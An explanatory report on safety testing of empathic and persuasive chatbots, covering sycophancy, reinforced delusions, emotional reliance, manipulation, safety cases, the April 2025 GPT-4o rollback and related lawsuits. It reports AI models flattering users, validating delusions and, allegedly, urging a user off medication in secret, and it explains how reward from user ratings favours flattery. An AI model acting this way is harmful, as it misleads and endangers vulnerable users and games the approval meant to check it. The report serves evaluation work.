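# Safety testing of empathic and persuasive AI systems before release: what a sufficient evaluation would need to cover

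## What is tested, and what a safety case has to show

Safety testing of empathic and persuasive AI is meant to establish, before a system is released to the public, whether its conversations are likely to harm users. Here, a system counts as empathic if it produces words or a tone of voice that acknowledge what a person feels, whether or not any feeling or understanding lies behind them. Nearly all of these systems run on large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to produce plausible replies.

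Empathic and persuasive AI systems come in several forms. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. A therapy chatbot offers something closer to counselling. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are mainly for practical tasks, but people also talk to them about break-ups and sleepless nights. Voice systems may infer a speaker's mood from pitch and pace as well as words. Some systems are built to persuade, including sales agents, campaign bots, and coaches that customers pay to push them.

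A chatbot's label is a poor guide to which tests it needs. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), cites a Pew survey in which 14% of American adults used chatbots for companionship or emotional support. The UK's AI Security Institute found that about a third of its respondents had used chatbots for emotional support within a year. JCOTS saw no point in policy distinguishing "AI companions" from chatbots that people happen to use as companions, since the risks come from the same technology and design features. The report also notes more than 50 cases of psychological crisis documented by the New York Times, and five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI as of November 2025. These cases and allegations don't show how common such harm is. JCOTS found little evidence so far of a causal link across whole populations. It also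 found a lack of independent, verifiable safety testing.

### Five hazards, and how long each takes to appear

| Hazard | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mishandled suicidal crisis | A user writes that he does not want to be alive tomorrow; the chatbot sympathises and offers no route to help. | One reply if the user is explicit, otherwise a long conversation |
| Reinforced delusion | A user believes the chatbot is a god with a message for her; the chatbot plays along. | A long conversation |
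| Emotional reliance | A user stops seeing friends because the chatbot is always free in the evening. | Weeks |
| Manipulation of beliefs or spending | A companion hints that it will be lonely unless the user buys the paid tier. | The attempt in one reply, the effect over a conversation or longer |
| Misread emotion | A voice assistant takes an exhausted monotone for calm and carries on cheerfully. | One reply |

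Finer divisions are possible. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) sorts 51,693 harmful replies into 15 patterns of failure.

A tester can catch a misread emotion in a single exchange. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test cases) for supportive conversation, gives the example of a user who leads a team and is frustrated with a late colleague. A reply that describes the user as "traumatized" fails because the user never reported that feeling. One reply is also enough to test how a system responds to an explicit suicidal statement. But people in crisis are not always explicit, and the danger changes as they go from thinking about suicide to planning it. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) therefore follows a user through five stages of risk. Its review of the field found no existing benchmark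 that had tested companion apps and general assistants on the same conversations.

Delusions take longer to reinforce, and the main suspected cause is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interests. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models this process mathematically. A simulated user starts by giving a hypothesis a 50% probability, then updates that figure by the rules of probability over 100 rounds of conversation. The researchers varied the bot's sycophancy rate from zero upwards and ran 10,000 conversations at each setting. At higher rates, the user spiralled into a false belief in more conversations, beyond the effect of a bot that merely makes things up. No real person took part, so the model gives no rate for actual users. It does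 show that a user can spiral without being irrational, and a tester who stopped after the first reply would miss most of the spiral.

Emotional reliance is unhealthy dependence on or attachment to an AI system at the cost of other relationships or wellbeing. It is a change in a person's life that takes weeks to develop, so a transcript can show only whether the model encourages it. Finding out whether users then stop calling their friends requires a study that follows real users. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for this encouragement, treats it as separate from sycophancy. A model can agree with a false sum without deepening anyone's attachment, and it can press for a closer bond than the user wanted without endorsing anything untrue.

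An evaluator can spot a manipulative tactic such as a guilt-laden sales line at once, but not its effect on the user's bank balance. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) add in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that long exchanges let a system shift a user's belief in steps the user may never notice.

### Persuasion, manipulation and two places to look for harm

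Persuasion is any influence that aims to change a person's beliefs or behaviour, whether by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason. According to El-Sayed and colleagues, it exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, whereas rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Deception is manipulation that plants a false belief. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because the target cannot realistically resist it.

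An appeal to emotion is not manipulative in itself. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that good deliberation includes relevant emotional information, which is especially important for systems that communicate in an emotional way. They also concede that the line between legitimate appeals and manipulation is hard to draw in practice. In their example, a fitness coach cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming the client about his body. Their definition of manipulation covers outputs likely to degrade a person's decision-making, so testers don't have to establish what the model intended.

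Persuasion can cause harm through its process or its outcome. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, that manipulation always causes process harm because it fails to respect the person's own deliberation. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person. Either harm can occur without the other. A chatbot that uses invented statistics to frighten a smoker into quitting causes process harm, even though quitting improves his health. El-Sayed and colleagues describe the reverse case, in which good reasons persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal, but the child turns out to be allergic to it.

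Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Before release, a developer has few outcomes to examine, but testers can observe how the model behaves. This is one of Akbulut and colleagues' reasons for testing the process as well as outcomes.

### Capability, propensity and efficacy

Capability is what a system can do when someone tries to elicit it. Propensity is how often it shows a behaviour, such as a manipulative cue, under stated conditions. Efficacy is how much it changes what people believe or do, compared with a control group.

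A developer could run three tests of how a companion chatbot responds when a user says goodnight. To test capability, the developer instructs the chatbot to guilt the user into staying and checks whether it can write such a message. To test propensity, the developer runs a thousand ordinary goodnights without that instruction and counts the replies that use guilt. Testing efficacy requires human participants. The developer randomly assigns them to a version that sends such messages or one that does not, then compares how long each group stays.

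These measurements cannot replace one another. Akbulut and colleagues found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, so a low count of manipulative cues does not prove that the effect is small. Voice is another gap. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), DeepMind's summary of that work, lists audio, video and images as still to be studied.

### The same warm reply, two users

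An ordinary content test evaluates one reply at a time. The tester sends a prompt, and a grader (a human or a language model that scores test conversations against a written standard) checks the reply for forbidden material. This works well for weapon-building instructions, which are dangerous whoever reads them, but badly for comforting replies, whose safety can depend on the reader. "That sounds painful, and what you're feeling makes sense" is a kind reply to someone after a funeral, but it can seem like agreement to someone who has just said that the neighbours are sending him messages through the television.

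Clinicians who treat psychosis try to acknowledge a patient's distress without endorsing the delusional belief, an approach that Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) call non-collusive empathy in *Lost in Delusion*. To test whether chatbots do this, the researchers created 30 synthetic personas from 40 real cases. Each persona had two matched versions, one with distress alone and one with the same distress plus a delusion. The personas were used as simulated users, meaning language models or scripts that play a person in a test conversation, and each talked with the chatbot for 16 turns.

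When users expressed distress but no delusion, all six models confirmed delusional content in fewer than 6% of turns. When users also expressed a delusion, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed below 5%, Llama-3.3-70B reached 41%, and three smaller open models reached 53–61%. In these delusional conversations, 73–81% of the open models' turns that validated the user's emotions also confirmed delusional content or enabled harm, compared with 28–38% in the matched conversations without a delusion. The models would still have passed a test of distress recognition alone, because when the researchers had them assess the user's distress, they rated it as moderate in at least 88% of turns during the last and most dangerous phase.

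The users were synthetic, human raters agreed only fairly well about the empathy scores, and the two strongest models hardly failed, so the percentages are a poor guide to the best current products. The case for testing with matched pairs is stronger, because the fault showed up only when the pairs were compared.

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had a language-model grader score the same health and finance advice from three leading models twice, first without any information about the user and then with a user profile. The advice scored about 5 out of 7 ("safe") without the profile, but 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when the profile described a highly vulnerable user. Rewriting the prompts to include what users would probably disclose about themselves did not close the gap. The researchers present the study as exploratory and did not formally validate the grader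 against human experts. The direction of the drop is easy to believe, but its size is uncertain because a grader may mark down almost any advice when given a list of the user's misfortunes.

An evaluation should not penalize all warmth. Pulipaka and colleagues score sycophancy and empathy separately, because a sycophancy score alone would count a model as improved when it had only become colder. In their tests of eight models, sustained pressure tended to make a model gradually give in and agree with the user, while instructions to prioritize accuracy tended to make it dismissive of the user.

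### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British regulation formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965. They spread more widely after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Critics then objected that checking a design against fixed rules did not push developers to think through the safety of the whole system (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI*).

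One of those accidents was the explosion and fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 and killed 167 people. Regulations followed in 1992, and after a transition that ended in November 1995, operators could lawfully run an offshore installation in British waters only if the regulator had accepted its safety case. The Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reported evidence of a substantial reduction in risk, at a cost to the industry of £1.2–1.4 billion. It acknowledged that the industry's own response to the disaster had also contributed.

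A system counts as unsafe until the argument in its safety case is convincing. The case starts with a main claim, for example that a companion chatbot responds acceptably to adult users in suicidal crisis. The argument breaks this claim into smaller ones and explains why they together are enough to establish it. The smaller claims might be that the chatbot recognises a crisis, that it offers a route to help, and that it still does both late in a long conversation. In other cases, the argument is that the system is unable to do the harm, that controls prevent it, or that the system is trustworthy. Evidence supports the smallest claims. Assumptions state the conditions on which the argument depends, for instance that the users really are adults and that the developer will not swap the underlying model.

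A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are evidence that a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are flaws in the support for it. In its example of an undercutting defeater, engineers validated their method of judging test results on the previous version of the system. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a grader whose scores matched clinicians' scores when both assessed last year's model.

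Evidence may come from trials with people, from simulated users, or from behavioural red-teaming, in which testers look for conversations where the system behaves harmfully. Developers report their safety tests at release in a system card. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer can then carry out its own examination against stated criteria and look for defeaters that the developer missed. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after testing and safeguards.

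How much a test result is worth depends on whether an unsafe system would have produced it too. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking about this with a measure from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, in which c is the claim, ¬c its negation and e the evidence:

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

A value near zero means weak evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot that handles crises well passes a single-reply test 99% of the time, and one that goes wrong only late in long conversations passes it 95% of the time. A pass then scores 0.02. If a long-conversation test lowers only the second chatbot's pass rate, to 20%, a pass scores 0.66. Bloomfield and Rushby in most cases prefer rough judgements of low, medium and high to numbers, but this example shows why many single-reply passes can add little evidence.

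Confidence in an argument also falls as more of its components have to hold. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined part of a safety case about cyber-attacks in which seven independent components all had to hold. Being 95% confident in the whole required 99.3% confidence in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in the whole is only about 70%. Several separate lines of argument for the same claim might ease the problem.

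Safety engineers doubt that AI developers use safety cases properly. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because test planes did not crash, whereas safety cases for AI tend to rest on the developer having found nothing wrong at release. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work. Critics think they create false assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective.

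On the engineers' view, the safety case for a companion chatbot would have to start with training. Aquilina and colleagues cite evidence that training a model for conversational warmth makes it more likely to validate false beliefs, so the case would have to cover the decision to train for warmth. It would also have to continue after launch. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) want developers to monitor users for mental-health risks after release, whether or not they intended the product for clinical use.

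## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its most widely used model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI published an explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Neither post gives test scores or sample sizes, so the account below relies largely on OpenAI's own statements.

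OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reported that users were soon sharing screenshots of fawning replies. OpenAI said the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Late on Sunday, the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

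### What changed in training

OpenAI starts each ChatGPT update from a model that has already learned from a large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate ideal answers written by people or by existing models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

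The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of the model's replies. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality carries 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, at 0.74 to 0.58. If the two carry equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.70 to 0.65, and training starts to favour flattery although nobody asked for it. This reversal happens once the weight on quality falls below about 57%, so a modest change in the weights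 can change which reply training favours.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post includes an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so how much the thumbs ratings contributed is unknown.

### The checks before release

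| Check | What OpenAI examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to experienced staff who spent a long time talking with it | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
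| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI published no separate result |
| A/B test (a live comparison between versions) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published standard for how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but the company had not made their work part of the release process. A safety case would have exposed this gap, because OpenAI would have had no evidence for the claim that the model was not sycophantic.

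The safety evaluations were unlikely to catch sycophancy. They mostly covered deliberate misuse, and someone who sincerely asks whether to confront his family tonight has no bad intent. Even a sycophancy test might not have stopped the release, because OpenAI used its existing tests for hallucination (stating invented things as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

The remaining evidence came from the expert testers. Their unease was vague, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, though in hindsight it looks like a warning that managers ignored. OpenAI has not said how many testers objected, or how often they make similar remarks about updates that turn out fine. If they make them about every update, managers could have learned little from them. Still, the company could have asked for the conversations that had bothered the testers and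 run similar prompts through the old and new versions.

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said this was the wrong decision.

### Why user approval misleads

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply when they read it. This is a fair guide to the quality of computer code, because the user soon finds out whether the code runs. But the user may not learn whether personal advice was good until months later, if ever. A model that tells a user his resignation letter is brave can get a higher rating for worse advice. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in human evaluators to make answers look better without being better.

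For the April 2025 update, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to evaluate it in the A/B test. The test therefore partly measured whether training had made users more likely to click thumbs-up, and it could not show whether the replies had improved or had only become more pleasing.

Users' preference for an update can count as evidence that it is sycophantic, under the measure of evidence that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Suppose the claim is that an update is not sycophantic, and the evidence is that users prefer it to the old version. Suppose also, again with invented figures, that sound updates win such comparisons 70% of the time and sycophantic ones 90%. The score is then (0.7 − 0.9) / (0.7 + 0.9), or about −0.13, which makes a win with users weak evidence against the claim. The score is negative whenever sycophantic updates win more often than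 sound ones.

Averages also hide harm to the people most at risk. If one user in a thousand is in crisis, an A/B test with 10,000 users, each giving one rating, would include about ten such people. Even if all ten switched from approval to disapproval with the new version, overall approval would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. With approval at around 70%, chance alone typically moves the result by more than four times as much. Some of the ten might well give a thumbs-up, since a person whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed has little reason to complain. Among 500 million weekly users, the same share would be 500,000 people.

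Usage patterns are also hard to interpret. A user may come back every evening because the help is good or because he has stopped calling his friends. In its first post on the update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it would help less with emotional reliance, since a dependent user can stay satisfied for a long time.

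User feedback is still worth collecting, even though approval is a poor reason to release a model, because complaints give developers good reason to investigate. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user feedback helped reveal the update's problems over its first weekend.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, based on testers' judgement or indirect measurements, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process, would give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision, and would in some cases let volunteers try a model before launch. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but said it would announce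 even subtle updates in future and list their known limitations.

OpenAI has since done some of this, including adding release tests for emotional reliance. There seems to be no public account of whether it has kept all of its promises or ever held back a model because of its personality alone. The promise to block launches is hard to check because OpenAI set no threshold for how sycophantic a model may be or how uneasy its testers must feel, and a cancelled launch usually leaves no public trace. An outside auditor would need a dated record of the tests run on each update, the objections raised and the reasons for the final decision.

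The rollback removed one update but left GPT-4o in service. OpenAI pulled the model from its consumer app on 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, and now calls it discontinued. The parents who filed the lawsuit allege that in early 2026, more than nine months after the rollback, GPT-4o guided their daughter off her seizure medication and urged her to keep the plan from her doctors. OpenAI contests the claims, which no court has tested. OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced, but a comparison with a bad update cannot establish that the restored version was safe.

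### The Raine family's claim about the 2024 launch

A separate dispute concerns the testing of GPT-4o before its original release in May 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian after whom Adam's Law is named, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The sycophantic update played no part in his death because it was released two weeks later. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their claims about the testing are allegations, and no court is known to have ruled on them.

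In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that Altman knowingly sped up the launch and bypassed safety protocols, and that people at the company shortened the testing and overrode recommendations to delay. They attribute this to competition with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", according to the suit as quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2025). They expect to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release, according to a press release from the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group that represents families in related cases.

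The Raines and other plaintiffs allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned testing into a single week. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same claim, as do complaints from November 2025 covered in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. The plaintiffs say Altman chose to release GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 because Google planned to present its Gemini model the next day. The Raines also allege that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming, as Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege* reports.

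The Raines also allege that on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch, OpenAI replaced a rule that ChatGPT should refuse to discuss self-harm. They say the new instruction was to let users feel heard and never quit the conversation, while not encouraging self-harm. If the model's behaviour changed that late, testers had less than a week to find out how it handled a user who kept returning to the subject.

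Internal schedules and test records could settle whether OpenAI cut testing short, but they would not by themselves show that more time would have prevented the harm. The Raines describe a relationship that developed over thousands of chats, and extra weeks of single-prompt tests would probably have missed it. They also say that their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, an increase that would have looked like success on a chart of user engagement.

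OpenAI's statement, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), does not address the testing claim. In it, the company offers sympathy to the family, says the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and says it gave the court the transcripts under seal. In its formal answer, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). It also attributed the harm to his "misuse" of the product and pointed to terms of use that forbid asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

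The figure of 100 referrals and the family's account of the other replies could both be accurate. A test that checked only whether ChatGPT mentioned a source of help would have passed those referrals, whatever else it told him. The misuse argument may matter in court, but it is not a reason to exclude such users from safety tests. By May 2025, OpenAI was testing how its models answered questions about suicide.

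The Raines' case has moved slowly. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with 11 others in San Francisco, against the Raines' wishes, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq early that year, the court had not yet decided whether OpenAI owed a duty, the product was defective or it caused the death. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

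Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). As of 1 December, families in the San Francisco litigation were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

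## OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for distress and emotional reliance

In October 2025, six months after withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI published results from two new test sets in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). One set covers emotional reliance and the other covers mental health, meaning conversations where the user shows signs of isolated delusions, psychosis or mania (a state of abnormally high energy that can badly impair judgement). OpenAI already had tests for self-harm. The addendum compares the 15 August version of GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, with the 3 October update. The new sets did not exist when the August version launched, so OpenAI tested it on them afterwards.

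### How a conversation becomes a score

According to its blog post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI first writes a "taxonomy" for each kind of sensitive conversation, a guide that describes ideal and undesired replies. Outside mental-health experts review the definitions. OpenAI then collects conversations that are likely to draw a bad reply, built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Each new set contains more than 1,000 conversations.

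The model under test replies to each conversation, and a language model grader checks the reply for content that OpenAI's policy disallows. The score is the share of replies with no such content, which are labeled "not_unsafe". On 1,000 conversations, a score of 0.926 means that the grader found a violation in 74 replies. The other 926 could still be cold, vague or useless, because the grader checks only for disallowed content.

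OpenAI's wording blurs the difference between avoiding disallowed content and behaving as desired. In the addendum, OpenAI reports the share of the October version's mental-health replies with no disallowed content as 0.926. In the blog post, it describes what seems to be the same result as 92% of replies being "compliant with our desired behaviors", which sounds like a much higher standard.

The grader can find only the faults that the policy names. OpenAI published a model reply to a user who says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The reply tells the user that they deserve connection with others, offers to be there "anytime you want to think out loud", and ends by asking what makes these conversations easier than talking to people. A clinician worried about emotional reliance might object to that ending because it invites the user to continue the conversation. If the policy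 does not count that as a fault, a chatbot could end every reply that way and still score 1.0.

### Before and after the October update

| Test set | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |

The August version broke OpenAI's policy in almost three-quarters of the mental-health conversations and about half of those on emotional reliance. OpenAI chose these conversations for their difficulty and warns in the addendum that the results are not failure rates for ordinary use. Choosing difficult conversations was reasonable because crisis conversations are so rare that a random sample would contain few of them, and a test on which every model scores nearly 100% cannot show whether the next one is better.

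Picking hard cases can also distort comparisons between models. If two models each failed 2% of all crisis conversations, but never the same ones, the first would score close to zero on a test built from its own failures and the second would score close to 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges this effect for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. OpenAI expected older models to score lower because the prompts had been written to defeat them. It is unknown how much of the October improvement has the same cause.

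On the test sets, violations fell by about 90% for mental health and 95% for emotional reliance. Other measurements showed smaller gains. OpenAI estimated that in real traffic, replies falling short of its standard became 65% rarer in mental-health conversations and about 80% rarer in those on emotional reliance. Clinicians who rated replies to difficult conversations found 39% fewer undesired replies on mental health, 52% fewer on self-harm and 42% fewer on emotional reliance, but they compared against GPT-4o, an older model than the August version.

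That baseline makes the clinicians' result look modest. In August, OpenAI said that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer "non-ideal" responses than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. A further 65% cut in October would mean the new version gave about 74% fewer than GPT-4o, nearly twice the improvement that clinicians saw. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different conversations and measures.

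One possible explanation is that OpenAI used its taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance. A model may learn to satisfy the grader without learning everything a psychiatrist would want, much as the April update may have learned what earns a thumbs-up. Neither October document says whether OpenAI kept the test conversations out of training. The distress tests need a separation between training and test data similar to that in some of Astra's jailbreak tests, for which OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used to generate training data.

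### How many users are at risk

OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the April 2025 figure of 500 million weekly users, those shares come to 750,000, 350,000 and 750,000 people. The groups overlap, so adding them would overstate the total. If ChatGPT mishandled conversations with 1% of the users who showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would affect 7,500 people a week.

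OpenAI says the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and its detection system has to allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases. When conditions are this rare, false alarms can make up much of the total. Suppose, with invented figures, that 500 people in a million are showing signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them finds 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, it adds about 300 people, and the reported rate is 0.07% although the true rate is 0.05%. The reported rate can also be too low, because a detector misses people who hide their distress or express it in ways it wasn't designed to recognize.

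### Clinicians disagree about good replies

Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies for OpenAI. They agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, a level OpenAI describes as fair reliability.

A pass mark means little until the developer decides how to count replies on which clinicians disagree. Suppose two clinicians judge 1,000 replies. Both approve 660, both reject 80, and they disagree on the other 260. The model scores 66% if a reply needs both clinicians' approval and 92% if one approval is enough. A developer with a pass mark of 90% could therefore release or hold back the same model by choosing the rule.

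Disagreement among clinicians also limits how high a pass mark can sensibly be. If their errors are random and independent, and each clinician is right with probability a, two of them agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². At 74% agreement, a is about 0.85, so a flawless model marked by a single clinician would score only about 85%. A majority vote among three clinicians would raise this to about 94%.

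Voting helps less when psychiatrists disagree about treatment, because a majority vote hides the disagreement without settling it. One psychiatrist may want a chatbot to question a delusion at once, while another may want it to calm the user first.

A language-model grader can produce a score of 0.976 because it applies one interpretation of the policy to every reply. This consistency makes it useful for comparing versions but doesn't show that the interpretation is right. A strict pass mark makes most sense for conversations on which clinicians agree, with disputed ones reported separately. Neither October document sets a pass mark.

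### OpenAI's tests since October 2025

Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI made both new sets part of its safety review before each release. The GPT-5.1 system card also gave new scores for the two earlier versions of GPT-5 Instant. GPT-5.1 came in an Instant version and a Thinking version, which reasons for longer before answering.

| Test set | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
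|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.785 |
| Mental health | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.684 |
| Self-harm: intent | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.909 | 0.958 |
| Self-harm: instructions | 0.858 | 0.943 | 0.950 | 0.950 |

The August version's score for emotional reliance rose from 0.507 to 0.688 between the two documents, which suggests that the test or the grader had changed. The October update's six-point gain on self-harm intent in the addendum disappeared in the later document. Anyone who compares scores from different cards can therefore mistake a change in the test for a change in the model.

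The comparison within the GPT-5.1 card is fairer, and it shows that GPT-5.1 Instant did worse than the October version. Its violation rate was about twice as high on mental health (11.7% against 5.6%) and four times as high on emotional reliance (5.5% against 1.4%). GPT-5.1 Thinking failed nearly a third of the mental-health conversations, though its predecessor had failed more than half. OpenAI released both GPT-5.1 models. ChatGPT reroutes some sensitive conversations to safer models, which should reduce the effect of a weak score as long as it detects that a conversation is sensitive.

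Some later tests follow a conversation as it develops. AI Productivity, a secondary source, reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking did better than every earlier model in its series on "dynamic" mental-health evaluations, presumably ones in which the simulated user reacts to the model. The AI blogger thezvi wrote in *GPT 5.5* that GPT-5.5 showed no improvement on OpenAI's distress measures, and complained that these measures only check for policy violations.

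For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI kept the group of tests that includes the emotional-reliance and mental-health sets. It now calls the measure the "safe completion rate", which is still the share of cases in which neither the reply nor any action the model takes breaks OpenAI's policy. Astra matched or outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on every safety evaluation. OpenAI advises against comparing these scores with those in older system cards, so the public cannot track progress from October 2025 to Astra.

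OpenAI also tested Astra on long self-harm conversations in which usually no single message reveals the danger. It reports significant gains on these tests, and also ran the same conversations with a safeguard that summarizes warning signs from a user's separate chats. OpenAI said that summaries of this kind covered self-harm and harm to others, but did not mention emotional reliance, which also builds up over many chats.

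In a separate set of tests, OpenAI checked whether Astra follows stricter rules for users under 18, including bans on romantic roleplay and on presenting itself as a substitute for real relationships. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, including emotional reliance. OpenAI ran these tests with its protections for teenagers switched on, but in actual use those protections apply only to people it knows or predicts to be under 18. A 15-year-old misclassified as an adult may therefore get different replies from those in the tests.

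### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, wrote artificial requests about suicide and self-harm and sorted them into three groups. Some show clear risk, such as a user in crisis asking about methods. Others are harmless, such as questions about suicide prevention research. In the rest, the user's intent is unclear, as when someone asks for help with a story or hints at distress. Without the harmless requests, a model could get a perfect safety score by refusing to discuss suicide at all.

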